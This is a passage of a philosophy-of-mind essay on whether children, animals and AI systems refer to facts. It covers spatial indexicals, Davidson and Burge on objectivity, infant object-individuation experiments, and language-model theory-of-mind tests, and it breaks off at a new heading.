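Suppose Mira is standing beside a table with a green apple on it. Jonas is at the window, with a red apple on the sill next to him. Mira says, "This apple over here is green." Jonas agrees, but he can't say so by repeating her words, because he would be talking about the red apple, and he would be wrong. He has to say, "That apple over there is green." If they swap places, they have to swap words as well, although neither apple has moved.

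"Here" and "there" are spatial indexicals, words whose reference depends on where the speaker is. No one could learn them by linking them to a particular look, since anything can be here, and anyone can say so. Mira has to grasp that the place she calls "here" is the place Jonas calls "there". To do so, she must at least implicitly take herself to be one thing among others in a shared space. Glauer and Hildebrandt call this an understanding of spatial perspectives and distinguish it from knowing that things look different from different angles. A round plate may look oval from the window, but that concerns whether the word "round" applies to it, whereas Mira and Jonas have to work out which thing they are talking about.

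If Mira thinks that the apple here is green, she also has to accept what Jonas says about the apple over there. Glauer and Hildebrandt conclude that her sentence contains several propositions, one for her position and one for each position from which somebody else might point. She must be able to consider them separately in order to see that they are true or false together. (They sometimes write as if there were also several states of affairs, although on the usual account there is only one.)

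### Considering what may be false

Suppose Jonas tells Mira, "The apple in the drawer is green." The drawer is shut and she has no opinion about what is in it, but she understands him because she knows how things would have to be for him to be right. Glauer and Hildebrandt rely here on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that to understand a proposition is to know what is the case if it is true. Mira can therefore consider the apple's being green without taking it to be a fact. Someone who could not do this could not distinguish facts from states of affairs that do not obtain.

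When people believe something, they believe that a state of affairs obtains. Glauer and Hildebrandt therefore hold that anyone who considers a state of affairs is already considering a possible belief. They call this an understanding of doxastic perspectives, which are points of view made up of what someone takes to be true, rightly or wrongly.

Glauer and Hildebrandt then combine the two abilities. Mira can consider the claim that the apple is green as Jonas would express it from where he stands, and also as something that may be false. They argue that this is the same as recognising that Jonas might be mistaken, which is what false-belief tests measure. If they are right, children cannot understand facts before they understand other people's perspectives, though Roessler and Perner's account requires them to do so.

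This last step seems too quick. Thinking that the apple may not be green is different from thinking that Jonas wrongly takes it to be green. A conventional chess program examines many positions that have not come about and keeps them apart from the position on the board. It can also show the board from either player's side, but it cannot represent an opponent who thinks that the queen is on a different square. The program may not consider anything in Glauer and Hildebrandt's sense, but it still handles mere possibilities and converts between two points of view without being able to represent anyone as mistaken. The step therefore needs an argument that a thinker could not do the same.

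Child development may give another reason for doubt. O'Madagain, in *Davidson and Husserl on the Social Origin of Our Concept of Objectivity*, points out that children can take another person's visual perspective at about three, well before they pass false-belief tests. He suggests that they still have to meet people who take a different attitude to the same proposition. Two people can look at an apple together in silence, but they can hardly attend together to the proposition that it is raining unless one says she believes it and the other says he does not. Glauer and Hildebrandt could reply that a three-year-old who works out what someone else can see may not yet have mastered "here" and "there". Estimates they have since collected put a full understanding of such words anywhere between the ages of three and seven, and they know of no study of when children learn to substitute one for the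 other. The ages therefore don't settle whether children acquire the two kinds of perspective together.

### A truth rule and a detection rule

Glauer and Hildebrandt also use two rules to distinguish thinking in terms of facts from merely responding to them. Someone who thinks in terms of facts follows a truth rule, which says that "a is F" is true if and only if a is F. To apply it, she needs to know which thing "a" stands for and what it takes to be F. A simpler system follows a detection rule, which is to respond "F" when F is present, and needs no term for a particular thing.

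Suppose Jonas says that a particular apple is green, and a device in the same room lights up whenever it detects the features of a green apple.

| The apple Jonas means | What else is in view | His sentence, by the truth rule | The device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, in view | Nothing | True | Lights up |
| Red, in view | A green apple | False | Lights up |
| Red, in view | Nothing | False | Stays dark |
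| Green, in a shut drawer | Nothing | True | Stays dark |

The rules agree in the first and third rows and disagree in the others. An engineer could make the device agree in the second row by having it respond only to the spot where Jonas is pointing, and in the fourth by adding a record of what went into the drawer. As with the observer who learned one law after another about colliding gliders, each addition would make the device match a speaker in more cases.

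Mira can also take back a mistaken claim, which a device that responds only to what is now present cannot do. Under a green lamp, a pale apple may set off the device and lead Mira to say that the apple is green. When someone switches off the lamp, the device goes dark. Mira can stop saying "green", but she can also say that the apple was not green a moment ago either, and that she was wrong. To do this, she has to treat her earlier claim as having been false all along, whatever she thought at the time.

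For a language model, the counterpart of a detection rule would be to accept a sentence when it resembles sentences that people usually accept. This rule would give the same results as the truth rule wherever people are mostly right, which is one reason researchers look inside models for a sign of truth separate from plausibility.

### The test of "here" and "there"

A thermostat on Jonas's wall also has a position from which Mira's apple is "over there". It has no perspective on the apple, because it does not understand that others could refer to the same thing from elsewhere. Glauer and Hildebrandt hold that appropriate use of spatial indexicals is sufficient to show that something has a perspective and not only a position. A speaker who uses "here" and "there" by their rules, including the rules for substituting one for the other, understands spatial perspectives. Since she uses them to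 make assertions, which can be true or false, she also understands doxastic perspectives and therefore refers to facts de dicto. They apply this criterion to any "person (or system)", not only to human beings.

But using words is behaviour, and the same paper denies that behaving like an adult is any evidence of reference to facts de dicto. The conflict would disappear if "appropriate" use meant use with an adult's understanding, but then the criterion would be no help, because we would have to know whether a speaker had that understanding before we could apply it. If appropriate use means only saying the right words in the cases we observe, Glauer and Hildebrandt's own argument applies to it, because a different ontology might produce the same words.

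The two claims are compatible if the argument against behaviour concerns only limited ranges of it, such as reaching for an apple or looking longer at a display. A creature that tracked features would probably do those things too. It would be much less likely to get "here" and "there" right when speakers change places, when a third person joins in, or when someone says over the telephone that it is raining here. By the odds in the previous section, a pass would then be strong evidence. This is the most sensible reading of the criterion, but accepting it means giving up the bold claim that matching behaviour is never evidence of a matching ontology. A pass would still not be a guarantee, because Block's lookup machine would also pass in any typed conversation of up to an hour.

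A fluent language model might meet the criterion as stated. One can tell it where Mira and Jonas are standing and ask what Jonas should say. How well current models do this in varied conditions is an empirical question, but even a perfect score would leave two difficulties.

Glauer and Hildebrandt's speaker uses "here" for her own position. A model that answers questions about Mira and Jonas tracks where other people are, and if it handles only text, it has no position of its own in the room. A novelist also writes "here" for characters in places she has never visited, but she learned the word by using it for her own position. A robot with a camera could do the same, so this difficulty does not apply to every AI system.

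The other difficulty comes from how the words might be learned. In later work, Glauer and Hildebrandt describe how a child who started with features alone could master them. She might first take "here" to mean "within the speaker's reach". It would then puzzle her that people who want the same spoon call it "this one here" and "that one there" and still agree. To make sense of this, she would learn when one word replaces the other, as a pattern among the words themselves. Only then would she use the pattern to order places as nearer to one speaker and further from another, and so arrive at the idea of a shared space containing particular things. Text contains many examples of the replacement pattern, and a language model might learn it without taking the last step. Correct substitution is therefore weaker evidence in a model trained on text than in a child, because a system that had learned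 only how these words replace each other would probably pass the test that a creature tracking the look of apples would probably fail.

### Facts without a location

The fact that 7 + 5 = 12 is not tied to any particular place. Glauer and Hildebrandt expressly set aside reference to abstract things such as numbers. For things that people can perceive, they follow the philosophers Gareth Evans and Ernst Tugendhat, who argued that all reference to them ultimately depends on words such as "this". That can cover Julius Caesar, whom people could once point to, but not the number twelve.

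The part of the analysis about belief applies fairly well to mathematics. Someone can wonder whether 91 is a prime number without having an answer, and can wrongly believe that it is (91 is 7 × 13). But Glauer and Hildebrandt describe this kind of wondering as considering a possibility, and 91 could not have been prime in the way that a green apple could have been red. They therefore have to use "possible" in the weaker sense of not yet ruled out by the thinker. This sense is enough for their purpose, because they only need someone who can understand a claim before deciding whether it is true.

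The spatial half of the analysis does not carry over to arithmetic. The nearest equivalent is that "91" and "7 × 13" pick out the same number, so whatever is true of one is true of the other. But a speaker can swap these expressions wherever she stands, and a pocket calculator can convert one into the other. A requirement only to switch between two names for the same thing would therefore be far too easy to meet. If we insist on spatial perspectives, however, a machine that did nothing but arithmetic could never refer to arithmetical facts de dicto, however well it distinguished proofs from mistakes. Glauer and Hildebrandt do not claim this, and nothing in their argument supports it. Their analysis is better read as an account of facts about things in space, and only the part about truth and error applies more widely.

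### Davidson on objective truth

Davidson (2001) went further in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, arguing that no creature can have beliefs without a concept of objective truth, and that only creatures in communication with others can have that concept. His essay "Rational Animals", first published in 1982 and reprinted in that book, discusses a story told by the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, but the dog stops at the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought we would be right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

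Davidson asks what exactly the dog is supposed to believe. The oak is the oldest tree nearby, but does the dog believe that the cat climbed the oldest tree nearby? It is hard to see what would make either answer right. Davidson also thinks the dog could not believe anything about a tree without many other beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow, need water and can burn. We could say instead that the dog believes of that oak, however it thinks of it, that the cat went up it. Davidson answers that even this implies some description under which the dog could pick out the tree. His notion of de re belief is therefore more demanding than Glauer and Hildebrandt's notion of de re reference, for which barking at the oak is enough.

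Unlike the dog, a language model can produce any number of true sentences about oaks, but it may never have encountered one. Davidson held that what a sentence means depends on its connections with the world through perception as well as on its connections with other sentences. He left open whether computers' origin is the only thing that prevents them from being rational.

Davidson's argument that belief requires a concept of belief relies on surprise. Suppose Mira opens a drawer expecting an apple and finds it empty. If she is surprised, and not merely startled, she realises that what she believed was false. According to Roskies in *Davidson's Master Argument*, Davidson took this kind of surprise to require the concept of a belief. Roskies objects that the argument fails however one understands that concept. If having it means being able to pass a false-belief test, then most two- and three-year-olds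 have no beliefs, although they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". If it means only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be, then infants and monkeys seem to have it without language, since they look longer at events that violate their expectations. For Roskies, it is enough that they register the mismatch and let what they see override what they expected.

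That standard is surely too low. A language model meets it throughout pre-training, when training always corrects its predictions towards the actual next word. This alone doesn't show that the model grasps a difference between reality and its own beliefs. So Davidson may still be right that surprise requires more than a mismatch followed by a correction, even if he is wrong that it requires language.

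Davidson is less convincing about why we need other people to acquire the idea of error. He thought the idea arises when two people respond to the same thing and to each other's responses, and those responses fail to match. O'Madagain argues that this is circular. Suppose a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbits says it when there is no rabbit. If the listener concludes that the speaker has a false belief, she already has the idea of error. If she only notices that her own expectation has failed, she didn't need the speaker, because she could have learned the same lesson from a red berry that turned out to be sour.

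Glauer and Hildebrandt require less than Davidson does in one respect. On their account, a thinker needs only an implicit understanding of belief, not beliefs about her own beliefs.

### Objectivity without a grasp of perspective

Tyler Burge rejects this line of thought in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) reports his view that representation first appears in perception, which adults share with infants and many animals. Representation can be this widespread because a perceiver does not have to represent the conditions that make perception possible. Burge holds that a perceiver need not represent the contrast between how things seem and how they are.

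Burge's main evidence is perceptual constancy, the ability to see something as unchanged while its effect on the senses changes. An apple eight centimetres across takes up about 4.6 degrees of Mira's field of view at one metre and about 1.5 degrees at three metres. Its image on her retina shrinks to a third of the width, yet the apple does not seem to shrink. Her visual system has separated what is due to the apple from what is due to her distance from it. Mira does not do this herself, and she needs no idea of a perspective to benefit from it. According to Burge, the resulting perception is objective because it is accurate or inaccurate about something independent of her. Her beliefs based on perception inherit this objectivity.

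Glauer and Hildebrandt can accept much of this. Burge himself says that perception has no propositional content, so seeing an apple's size correctly is not yet thinking that anything is a fact. They disagree with him about the beliefs, arguing that even if we simply perceived facts, a thinker would still have to distinguish true from false in order to take them as facts. They have since added that Burge describes perception by principles that only the theorist needs to grasp, and that on their terms such a description is de re and explains nothing. This is not entirely fair, because a theory of how the visual system allows for distance describes inner workings and can explain why the apple does not seem to shrink. But it leaves open whether the system represents the same apple throughout or only a stable pattern of features.

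In *Objectivity, perceptual constancy, and teleology in young children*, Peters (2020) uses Burge's ideas to defend the view that three-year-olds can think in terms of objective facts. He first considers the objection that representing things objectively requires the ability to represent the contrast between appearance and reality. He had also developed this objection in an unpublished manuscript with Hildebrandt, and it goes back to a theme in Strawson. Experiments suggest that three-year-olds cannot fully represent this contrast. When shown a sponge that looks like a rock, they tend to say either that it looks like a sponge or that it really is a rock. In a later experiment, most of them could tell a real chocolate bar from an eraser that looked like one when both were in front of them. But when they were given only the eraser, they failed to indicate both what it looked like and what it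 was.

Peters answers that a subject already shows a basic kind of objectivity if some process in it separates effects that reflect the surroundings from effects that don't, and if the subject treats only the first kind as real when it forms beliefs and acts. Size constancy satisfies this condition, and there is evidence that children have some size constancy from birth. O'Madagain had objected to a similar view on the grounds that things also keep a constant size in dreams, which we do not regard as objective. Peters replies by pointing to the requirement about action, since people who dream that a car is about to hit them do not jump out of bed. A robot that corrected for distance before reaching for an apple would come close to meeting Peters's condition, though one could dispute whether it forms beliefs.

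This basic, "incipient" objectivity is only the first of Peters's three stages. At the second, a child can herself distinguish appearance from reality. At the third, she also passes false-belief tests and has compared enough people's points of view to arrive at the idea of how things are from no particular point of view. Peters places the notions of truth and falsity at this third stage. His defence of three-year-olds therefore gives Roessler and Perner less than it seems to, because facts as Glauer and Hildebrandt understand them involve truth and falsity. A child at the first stage would represent the world objectively in one sense without yet referring to facts de dicto. Peters noted that Perner and his colleagues had not responded to the objection, and neither Perner nor Roessler seems to have published a reply since.

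Peters also gives an example in which the less advanced child gives the same answer as an adult. Claire wants some chocolate and walks into a room where the eraser is in plain view on a table. Will she go to the table? Anne, who takes the eraser for chocolate, says yes, because that is where the chocolate is. Ben knows that it is an eraser but does not yet understand that people act on false beliefs, so he says no, because there is no chocolate there. An adult says yes, because Claire will think that it is chocolate. Anyone who recorded only the yes or no would rank Anne with the adult and above Ben.

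## Experiments on infants, and machines that reproduce their results

To think that this apple is green, a child has to pick out one apple and treat it as the same apple when it moves or goes out of sight. Most developmental psychologists believe that infants have this ability, called object individuation, before their first birthday. If they are right, it develops years before children master "here" and "there", and Glauer and Hildebrandt are wrong to tie it to those words. The evidence is mainly how long infants look at toys or search for them.

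### Ducks, balls and screens

In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) first ran a version of the two-screen experiment with twenty-four ten-month-olds. Twelve of them saw identical toys appear in turn on the left and the right, with nothing crossing the gap between the screens. When the experimenter turned the screens aside, these infants looked at one toy for an average of 9.3 seconds and at two toys for 7.5 seconds. The other twelve saw a single toy travel back and forth behind both screens, passing through the gap each time. They looked longer at two toys than at one.

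Xu and Carey also tested infants with a single wide screen. A yellow duck came out on the left and went back, and then a white ball came out on the right and went back. Adults conclude that there are at least two toys behind the screen. A comparison group of infants who never saw the toys come out preferred looking at two different toys, for 11.7 seconds compared with 8.3 for one. Watching the duck and the ball emerge did not weaken this preference. Infants who saw this looked for 10.3 seconds at two toys and 7.3 at one, and fifteen of the sixteen preferred two. But if the experimenter first brought both toys out together, one on each side, the preference disappeared, and only five of sixteen infants looked longer at two.

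The infants had noticed the difference between a duck and a ball, since in a further experiment they soon looked less when one kind of toy kept appearing, but not when two kinds alternated. Ten-month-olds still failed when Xu and Carey used familiar things, such as a bottle and a cup, and let them look at each for as long as they liked. Twelve-month-olds succeeded. Twelve of the sixteen looked longer at two objects in the introductory trials, but only four did after watching the objects come out one at a time.

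Xu and Carey had designed the experiments to test what they called the object-first hypothesis, and they took the results as evidence for it. According to this hypothesis, infants start with a general concept of a physical object, which they follow by its place and path. Only later do they acquire concepts such as duck or ball, which tell them what changes a particular thing can go through. (The change at twelve months comes at about the age when infants begin to understand nouns. But in one of the groups of ten-month-olds that failed, parents thought that more than half the infants already understood "ball".)

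### A box to search

Looking time is an indirect measure of how many toys an infant expects. Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000), in *Bases for Object Individuation in Infancy*, therefore let infants search. An infant could reach into a black box through a cloth-covered slit in the front, but could not see inside. The experimenter took out two toys, such as a telephone and a book, let the infant play with each, and put them back. She then secretly removed one through the back of the box. After the infant reached in and found the other toy, the experimenter took it away, and the researchers recorded whether the infant kept searching during the next ten seconds.

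Half of the sixty-four infants saw the two toys side by side on top of the box, and half saw them only one at a time. Both the ten-month-olds and the twelve-month-olds who had seen the toys together kept searching for the missing one. Among those who had seen them one at a time, twelve of the sixteen twelve-month-olds reached in more often than when the box had held only one toy, but only four of the sixteen ten-month-olds did.

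Infants usually pass a searching test later than a looking test, because searching requires them to remember the hidden object and act on the memory. If the ten-month-olds had failed the looking task because it was too difficult, one would expect even twelve-month-olds to fail with the box. Van de Walle and her colleagues also considered whether infants might remember only a favourite toy and stop searching once they had it. Such infants would search equally after seeing the toys one at a time and after seeing them together, but the ten-month-olds did not.

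### Six tasks and two systems

Other experimenters had found that much younger infants seemed to use differences in appearance. In one study, which Van de Walle and colleagues discuss, infants of four and a half months watched a red ball go behind a screen and a blue box come out. They looked longer if the screen was too narrow to hide both objects.

In 2019 Stavans and colleagues tried to reconcile such findings by proposing that infants have two systems. An object-file system opens a mental file for each thing and follows it by location. It also uses categories, at first only broad ones such as human and non-human. A physical-reasoning system works out what kind of event is going on, for example one thing hiding another, and uses whatever features the infant has learned to treat as relevant to events of that kind. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, took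 over the table in which Stavans and colleagues sorted the experiments into six tasks:

| Task | What the infant sees | Hidden objects according to the object files | Hidden objects according to physical reasoning | What infants expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The same object each time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Two different objects, both in view at some point | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | Two objects from different broad categories, one at a time | 2 | 2 | 2 |
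| D | Two different objects from one category, one at a time | 1 | 2 | No expectation |
| E | As in D, but the test comes while the event is still going on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| F | One object goes behind a screen, and a different one from the same category comes out and stays in view | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The test with the duck and the ball behind the wide screen is an example of task D, or of task B if the infant has seen them together. On the two-system account, the two systems produce different counts of the objects in task D, and the infant forms no expectation. In tasks E and F, the infant's expectation follows the physical-reasoning system.

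Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer find that physical reasoning alone matches the infants' answer in five of the six tasks, all except D. The object files alone match it in three, A to C, where physical reasoning also does. They conclude that the object files contribute nothing, and that one system based on features might be enough.

The single system's five successes out of six are less impressive than the count suggests. Stavans and colleagues can account for all six tasks with their two systems and a rule for conflicts. The single system fails on task D, which has been tested in more studies than any of the others. The columns also give numbers of hidden objects, which is what a system designed to reason about objects would produce. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer suggest that infants may have expectations only about patterns of features, not about number. They therefore cannot claim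 the five successes until they show how a system that doesn't represent objects would arrive at expectations that match these numbers.

### The same results without objects

They do this by using "feature" to mean any difference that an infant can perceive. Features combine into patterns, so that a duck is a duck-like pattern and its movement is a change within a larger pattern. Infants learn from experience which patterns follow which. In task B, the infant has seen a small blue ball-like pattern beside a big red one, and she expects the same combination when the screen comes away. In task D, she has seen the two patterns only one after the other. She cannot expect a copy of what she saw, because she saw two different things, and she has not yet learned what such a change usually leads to, though she will have by twelve months.

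This is a reasonable account of the wide screen, and it doesn't require a conflict between two systems. The two-screen experiment is harder to explain this way, because the infants never saw two toys together. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer suggest that infants could use the edges where the screens meet the background, since a scene with two screens has more of these than a scene with one. But the edges can't explain why Xu and Carey's other group, which also had two screens with the same edges, showed the opposite preference.

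A feature-based explanation could instead rely on whether a duck-like patch crossed the gap. Infants may have learned that there is usually one patch behind the screens when a patch crosses the gap, and two when two patches appear but neither crosses. This is possible, but it is hard to explain how ten-month-olds, let alone four-month-olds, have seen enough pairs of screens to learn this. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer point out that every visible difference in number is also a difference in features, so some cue will always be available. They regard this as a strength of their approach, but it also means that very few results could count against it until someone specifies in advance which cues infants use.

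### The object-first answer

Object-first researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply to the article, apart from Butterfill's notes. But their theory already contains an answer to the article's main argument, which is that infants who could individuate objects would not fail at task D. That argument relies on the idea that an object's identity comes from where it is at different times.

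In task D, place and time do not determine how many things there are, because one thing could have gone back and forth behind the single wide screen. To conclude that there are two, the infant has to know that ducks do not turn into balls, which is knowledge about ducks. Some things do change radically, and Xu and Carey observe that a butterfly is the same animal as the caterpillar it came from. An infant who has the concept of an object but knows little about particular kinds is therefore right to have no opinion about the number. Ten-month-olds succeed when place and path do determine the number, as they do with two screens or with both toys in view. So failing task D is not good evidence that infants lack the concept of an object, although this does not show that they have it.

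Newer experiments by the object-first side also bear on task D. Lin et al. (2024) tested ninety-six nine-month-olds with pairs of objects that infants of this age usually fail to tell apart by number. The infants succeeded if each object had first appeared in a display of similarly shaped ones, such as a group of blocks or a group of cylinders. They also succeeded when one object had earlier supported the other. Lin et al. explain that in both cases the earlier scenes gave the object-file system a distinct label for each object, such as "block" or "formerly a support". A feature-based theorist could reply that the groups of blocks and cylinders only drew attention to shape. The result with the supporting object is harder for that theorist to explain, because nobody can see the object's earlier role when it later comes out from behind the screen. But the two objects looked different, so an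 infant could have associated the remembered event with an object's appearance.

A 2014 review, *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, reports another similarity between infants and adults. When infants see something for only a few seconds, they rely more on its path than on its appearance in treating it as the same thing. Anyone who follows objects has good reason to rely on the path. A theory of features can count the path as a feature, but it must then separately explain why the path should outweigh colour and shape.

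### The network and the robot

If a machine that processes only features behaves like an infant, a feature-based explanation of the infant's behaviour becomes more believable. The behaviour also becomes weaker evidence that infants track objects, because the machine's success raises the probability that a feature-tracker would pass the test. Hildebrandt and colleagues describe two such machines.

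Two artificial systems have reproduced results from experiments by Renée Baillargeon, who studied whether infants expect a hidden object to continue to exist. In 2003 Schlesinger trained a neural network on a simulation of some of these experiments, and its simulated eye movements were comparable to those of infants. In 2004 Lovett and Scassellati ran a physical version with a humanoid robot. A yellow cart rolled down a sloping track and passed briefly behind a screen. After a few repetitions the robot could predict the changes in its camera images and turned its cameras away, much as a bored infant looks away. It used only features, including the horizontal difference between the left and right camera images. The pattern of its camera movements was also comparable to the infants' looking.

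These machines support a narrower conclusion than the one Hildebrandt and colleagues need. They imitate infants in tests of whether a hidden thing persists, and neither had to work out whether a duck and a ball were one toy or two. Hildebrandt and colleagues also cite models from the late 1990s that they say reproduce both looking and searching in individuation experiments. One of these, by Munakata and colleagues, is by its own title about object permanence, which is again the question of whether hidden things persist. (Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer do not claim that infants work as these machines do. They use artificial systems to show that features could be enough.)

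The phrase "from features alone" can also mislead. If it describes the machine's input, it is true of infants as well, since the light that reaches a retina is not divided into ducks and balls. The question is whether the system builds representations of particular objects from this input. The designers of a simple robot can say what they built into it, but in a trained network the learning process determines what the units represent. Hildebrandt and colleagues mention a network that predicts the next frame of a video, and they say it does so without representing objects. They note that its predictions failed when someone shuffled the frames. A system that tracked objects would also fail with shuffled frames, so this result does not show whether the network represents objects.

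### People and vision models

Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer thought that adults differ from these networks. They cited a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which compared how well people and neural networks name what is in a picture. The two differed clearly, especially when the pictures were distorted. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer attributed this to the networks processing only patterns of features, while human adults individuate objects.

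In 2021, Geirhos and a larger group reported in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that the best models now did better than people on most of the group's sets of distorted pictures, at least when people saw each picture only for a moment. The models had trained on far more images, and some had learned from pictures paired with text. People and models still tended to get different pictures wrong. This difference in errors is better evidence about how a system works than a difference in scores, for the same reason that we learn more about an observer of the Game of Life from a peculiar mistake than from a correct answer.

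The test is not a good measure of individuation. Someone who recognises a bear in a blurred photograph has identified the kind of animal, but not which bear it is or whether she has seen it before. The networks' later success on such pictures, like any earlier failure, therefore does not show whether they represent individual objects.

### "That car"

Children and adults can also seem to agree until someone separates two cues that normally go together. Brody and Feiman (2024), in *Mapping Words to the World*, did this with a cartoon. Two cars and a duck sit on a shelf, and one car turns into a duck. A character then asks for "that car". Only the other car fits the word "car", but "that" suggests the toy everyone has just been talking about.

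Adults chose the transformed toy, now a duck, on 61.2% of such trials. Children aged three to five chose it only about 11% of the time when the character used the word for what the toy had been, whether the request was for "a car", "another car" or "that car". The groups were much more alike when the description fitted. Both chose the transformed toy more often for "that duck" than for "a duck" or "another duck", although adults made the distinction more sharply. An experimenter who used only fitting descriptions would have missed most of the difference between children and adults.

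In another of Brody and Feiman's experiments, the character asked for "that one", which describes nothing, and the children again favoured the toy they had just heard about. This suggests that young children have an idea of a particular toy and don't go only by features. They seem able to refer back to a toy, but insist that any description of it must be true now. The magic doesn't explain this insistence, because children also rarely picked out a toy by its old colour after a character had painted it a new one.

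### Identical toys with different pasts

Hildebrandt and colleagues propose tests that a child should not be able to pass by using features alone. In one, a child has several toys that look exactly alike, but one has a different history. For example, it may have come out of a different container, been a present to her, or fallen off the table and needed her help to fetch it. The experimenter then asks her to choose that toy from the group.

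A child who cannot individuate objects could still succeed by remembering the toy's surroundings, as Hildebrandt and colleagues admit. They expect that she won't, based on a study of nine-month-olds by Yoon, Johnson and Csibra. In that study, an adult either reached for an object or pointed at it while addressing the infant, and after a short delay either the object's location or its appearance had changed. Infants looked longer at a change of location if the adult had reached, but at a change of appearance if the adult had pointed. Hildebrandt and colleagues infer that drawing a child's attention to a toy narrows it to the toy's own features, which its copies share. They therefore predict that a child who cannot individuate objects will fail even if the special toy never goes out of sight. The prediction is bold and therefore useful, because such a child would refute it if she succeeded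 merely by keeping her eyes on the toy.

Several studies come close to this test. In *Examining Infants’ Individuation of Others by Sociomoral Disposition*, infants watched two identical-looking puppets come out from behind a screen one at a time, one to open a box and the other to close it. They looked equally long whether the screen then revealed one puppet or two. In an earlier experiment, where the same movements showed how a puppet was disposed towards others, their looking times differed between the two outcomes. The movements alone therefore can't explain how the infants told the puppets apart. A feature-based account would have to include the social setting in the pattern.

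Cacchione et al. (2020) report earlier research in which fourteen-month-olds could tell whether an object was the same one as before, even when it no longer had any of the visible features of its kind. Children master "here" and "there" much later, so this is evidence against the view that individuation depends on those words, unless the infants could have succeeded by following a pattern from one place to the next.

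Older children care about an object's past. In the five studies of *Children Seek Historical Traces of Owned Objects* (2016), children aged three to five searched for hidden signs of what had happened to an object, such as a mark from earlier handling, to find the one that belonged to somebody. College students did the same. A child who looks for a mark she cannot yet see must already suppose that one of the objects is the right one. But many children this age are learning to use "here" and "there", so both sides can accept the result.

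The other proposal tests whether a child guards against a mix-up. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer suggest using several toy fire engines that look identical, only one of which has a working siren. The child discovers this by playing with them. The experimenter then puts them into a closed box and shakes it, so that nobody can tell which is which. Later, the child has to put the engines away again and can choose between two boxes, one of which has compartments that keep them apart. A child who understands that she could lose track of the engine with the siren should prefer the compartments. If she can distinguish the engines only by their features, they are all alike to her, and she should choose at random.

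A single choice would show little, because a child who guesses picks the compartments half the time. But if eighteen or more of twenty children picked them, guessing would be unlikely, since twenty guessers would do this only about once in 5,000 experiments. The experimenter would also have to check that children do not simply like boxes with compartments. One way is to make the engine with the siren a different colour from the other engines for another group of children. These children can find it again after any amount of shaking, so they should care less about the compartments.

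Nobody seems to have published results of the siren test for children or for AI systems. A language model could answer a written version, but the right answer would be weak evidence, because advice about keeping similar things apart is common in text and the test itself has been in print since 2020. A robot would be a better subject. An experimenter could ask it to sound the siren later, without telling it how to store the engines, and compare what it does when the engines look alike with what it does when they don't.

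## Tests of language models on belief, knowledge and fact

A language model without a body can't search a box for a missing toy, so researchers have given models written versions of the tests that psychologists use with children and adults. False-belief tests are the most relevant to whether a model refers to facts, because one of Glauer and Hildebrandt's conditions for reference to facts de dicto is an understanding of false belief.

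### Adult scores on stories about belief

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people on tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Each model took each test in fifteen separate chats during 2023. The false-belief stories followed the pattern of the one about Maxi and his chocolate, and all three models correctly answered that the character would look for the object in its old place. To rule out answers copied from the training data, the researchers also wrote new stories with the same logic. The models scored almost perfectly on these, and five of 51 people made a mistake.

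*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow beliefs about beliefs, as adults can. The researchers wrote seven short stories and 140 true-or-false statements about them. Half of the statements concerned facts in the story. Each of the others concerned two to six mental states, one inside another, as in "I believe that you think that she knows". The researchers had 29,259 people judge one statement each, and tested five models in 2023 and early 2024. On the statements about mental states, people scored 90%, GPT-4 89% and Google's Flan-PaLM 84%. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" every time and so scored 50%.

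Street and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4 beat people on statements with six mental states, by 93% to 82%, but by their own test this difference was not statistically significant. The significant difference was on statements with five mental states, where people scored 98% and GPT-4 scored 82%. The researchers had many human answers to each statement and counted people as right whenever the majority was right, so the human scores don't describe a typical person. Since a majority usually does better than its average member, the comparison was probably a little hard on the models.

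People and models may score equally without having overcome the same difficulty. The test about Maxi is hard for a three-year-old because she has to set aside what she knows about where the chocolate is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no point of view of its own has nothing to set aside, so the test may be easier for it.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-olds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside the bag. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of".

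Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe this. When the bag was transparent, the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. The figure was 98% when Sam could not read, and 97% when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label. Even when Sam had put the popcorn in the bag and written the label herself, it was 87%. (The model was sensitive to much smaller changes too. In one version, typing two spaces instead of one before a sentence changed the likeliest answer to a different question about Sam.)

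Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it scores above 99%, yet we would conclude that it has memorised a table and can't multiply. Kosinski had argued that we must either credit models with a theory of mind or give up the tests we use on children. Ullman rejected this dilemma on the grounds that we know something about how people arrive at their answers. A test can be valid for people because they have few ways of passing it without understanding belief, while a machine may have others.

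### Simpler rules that give the right answer

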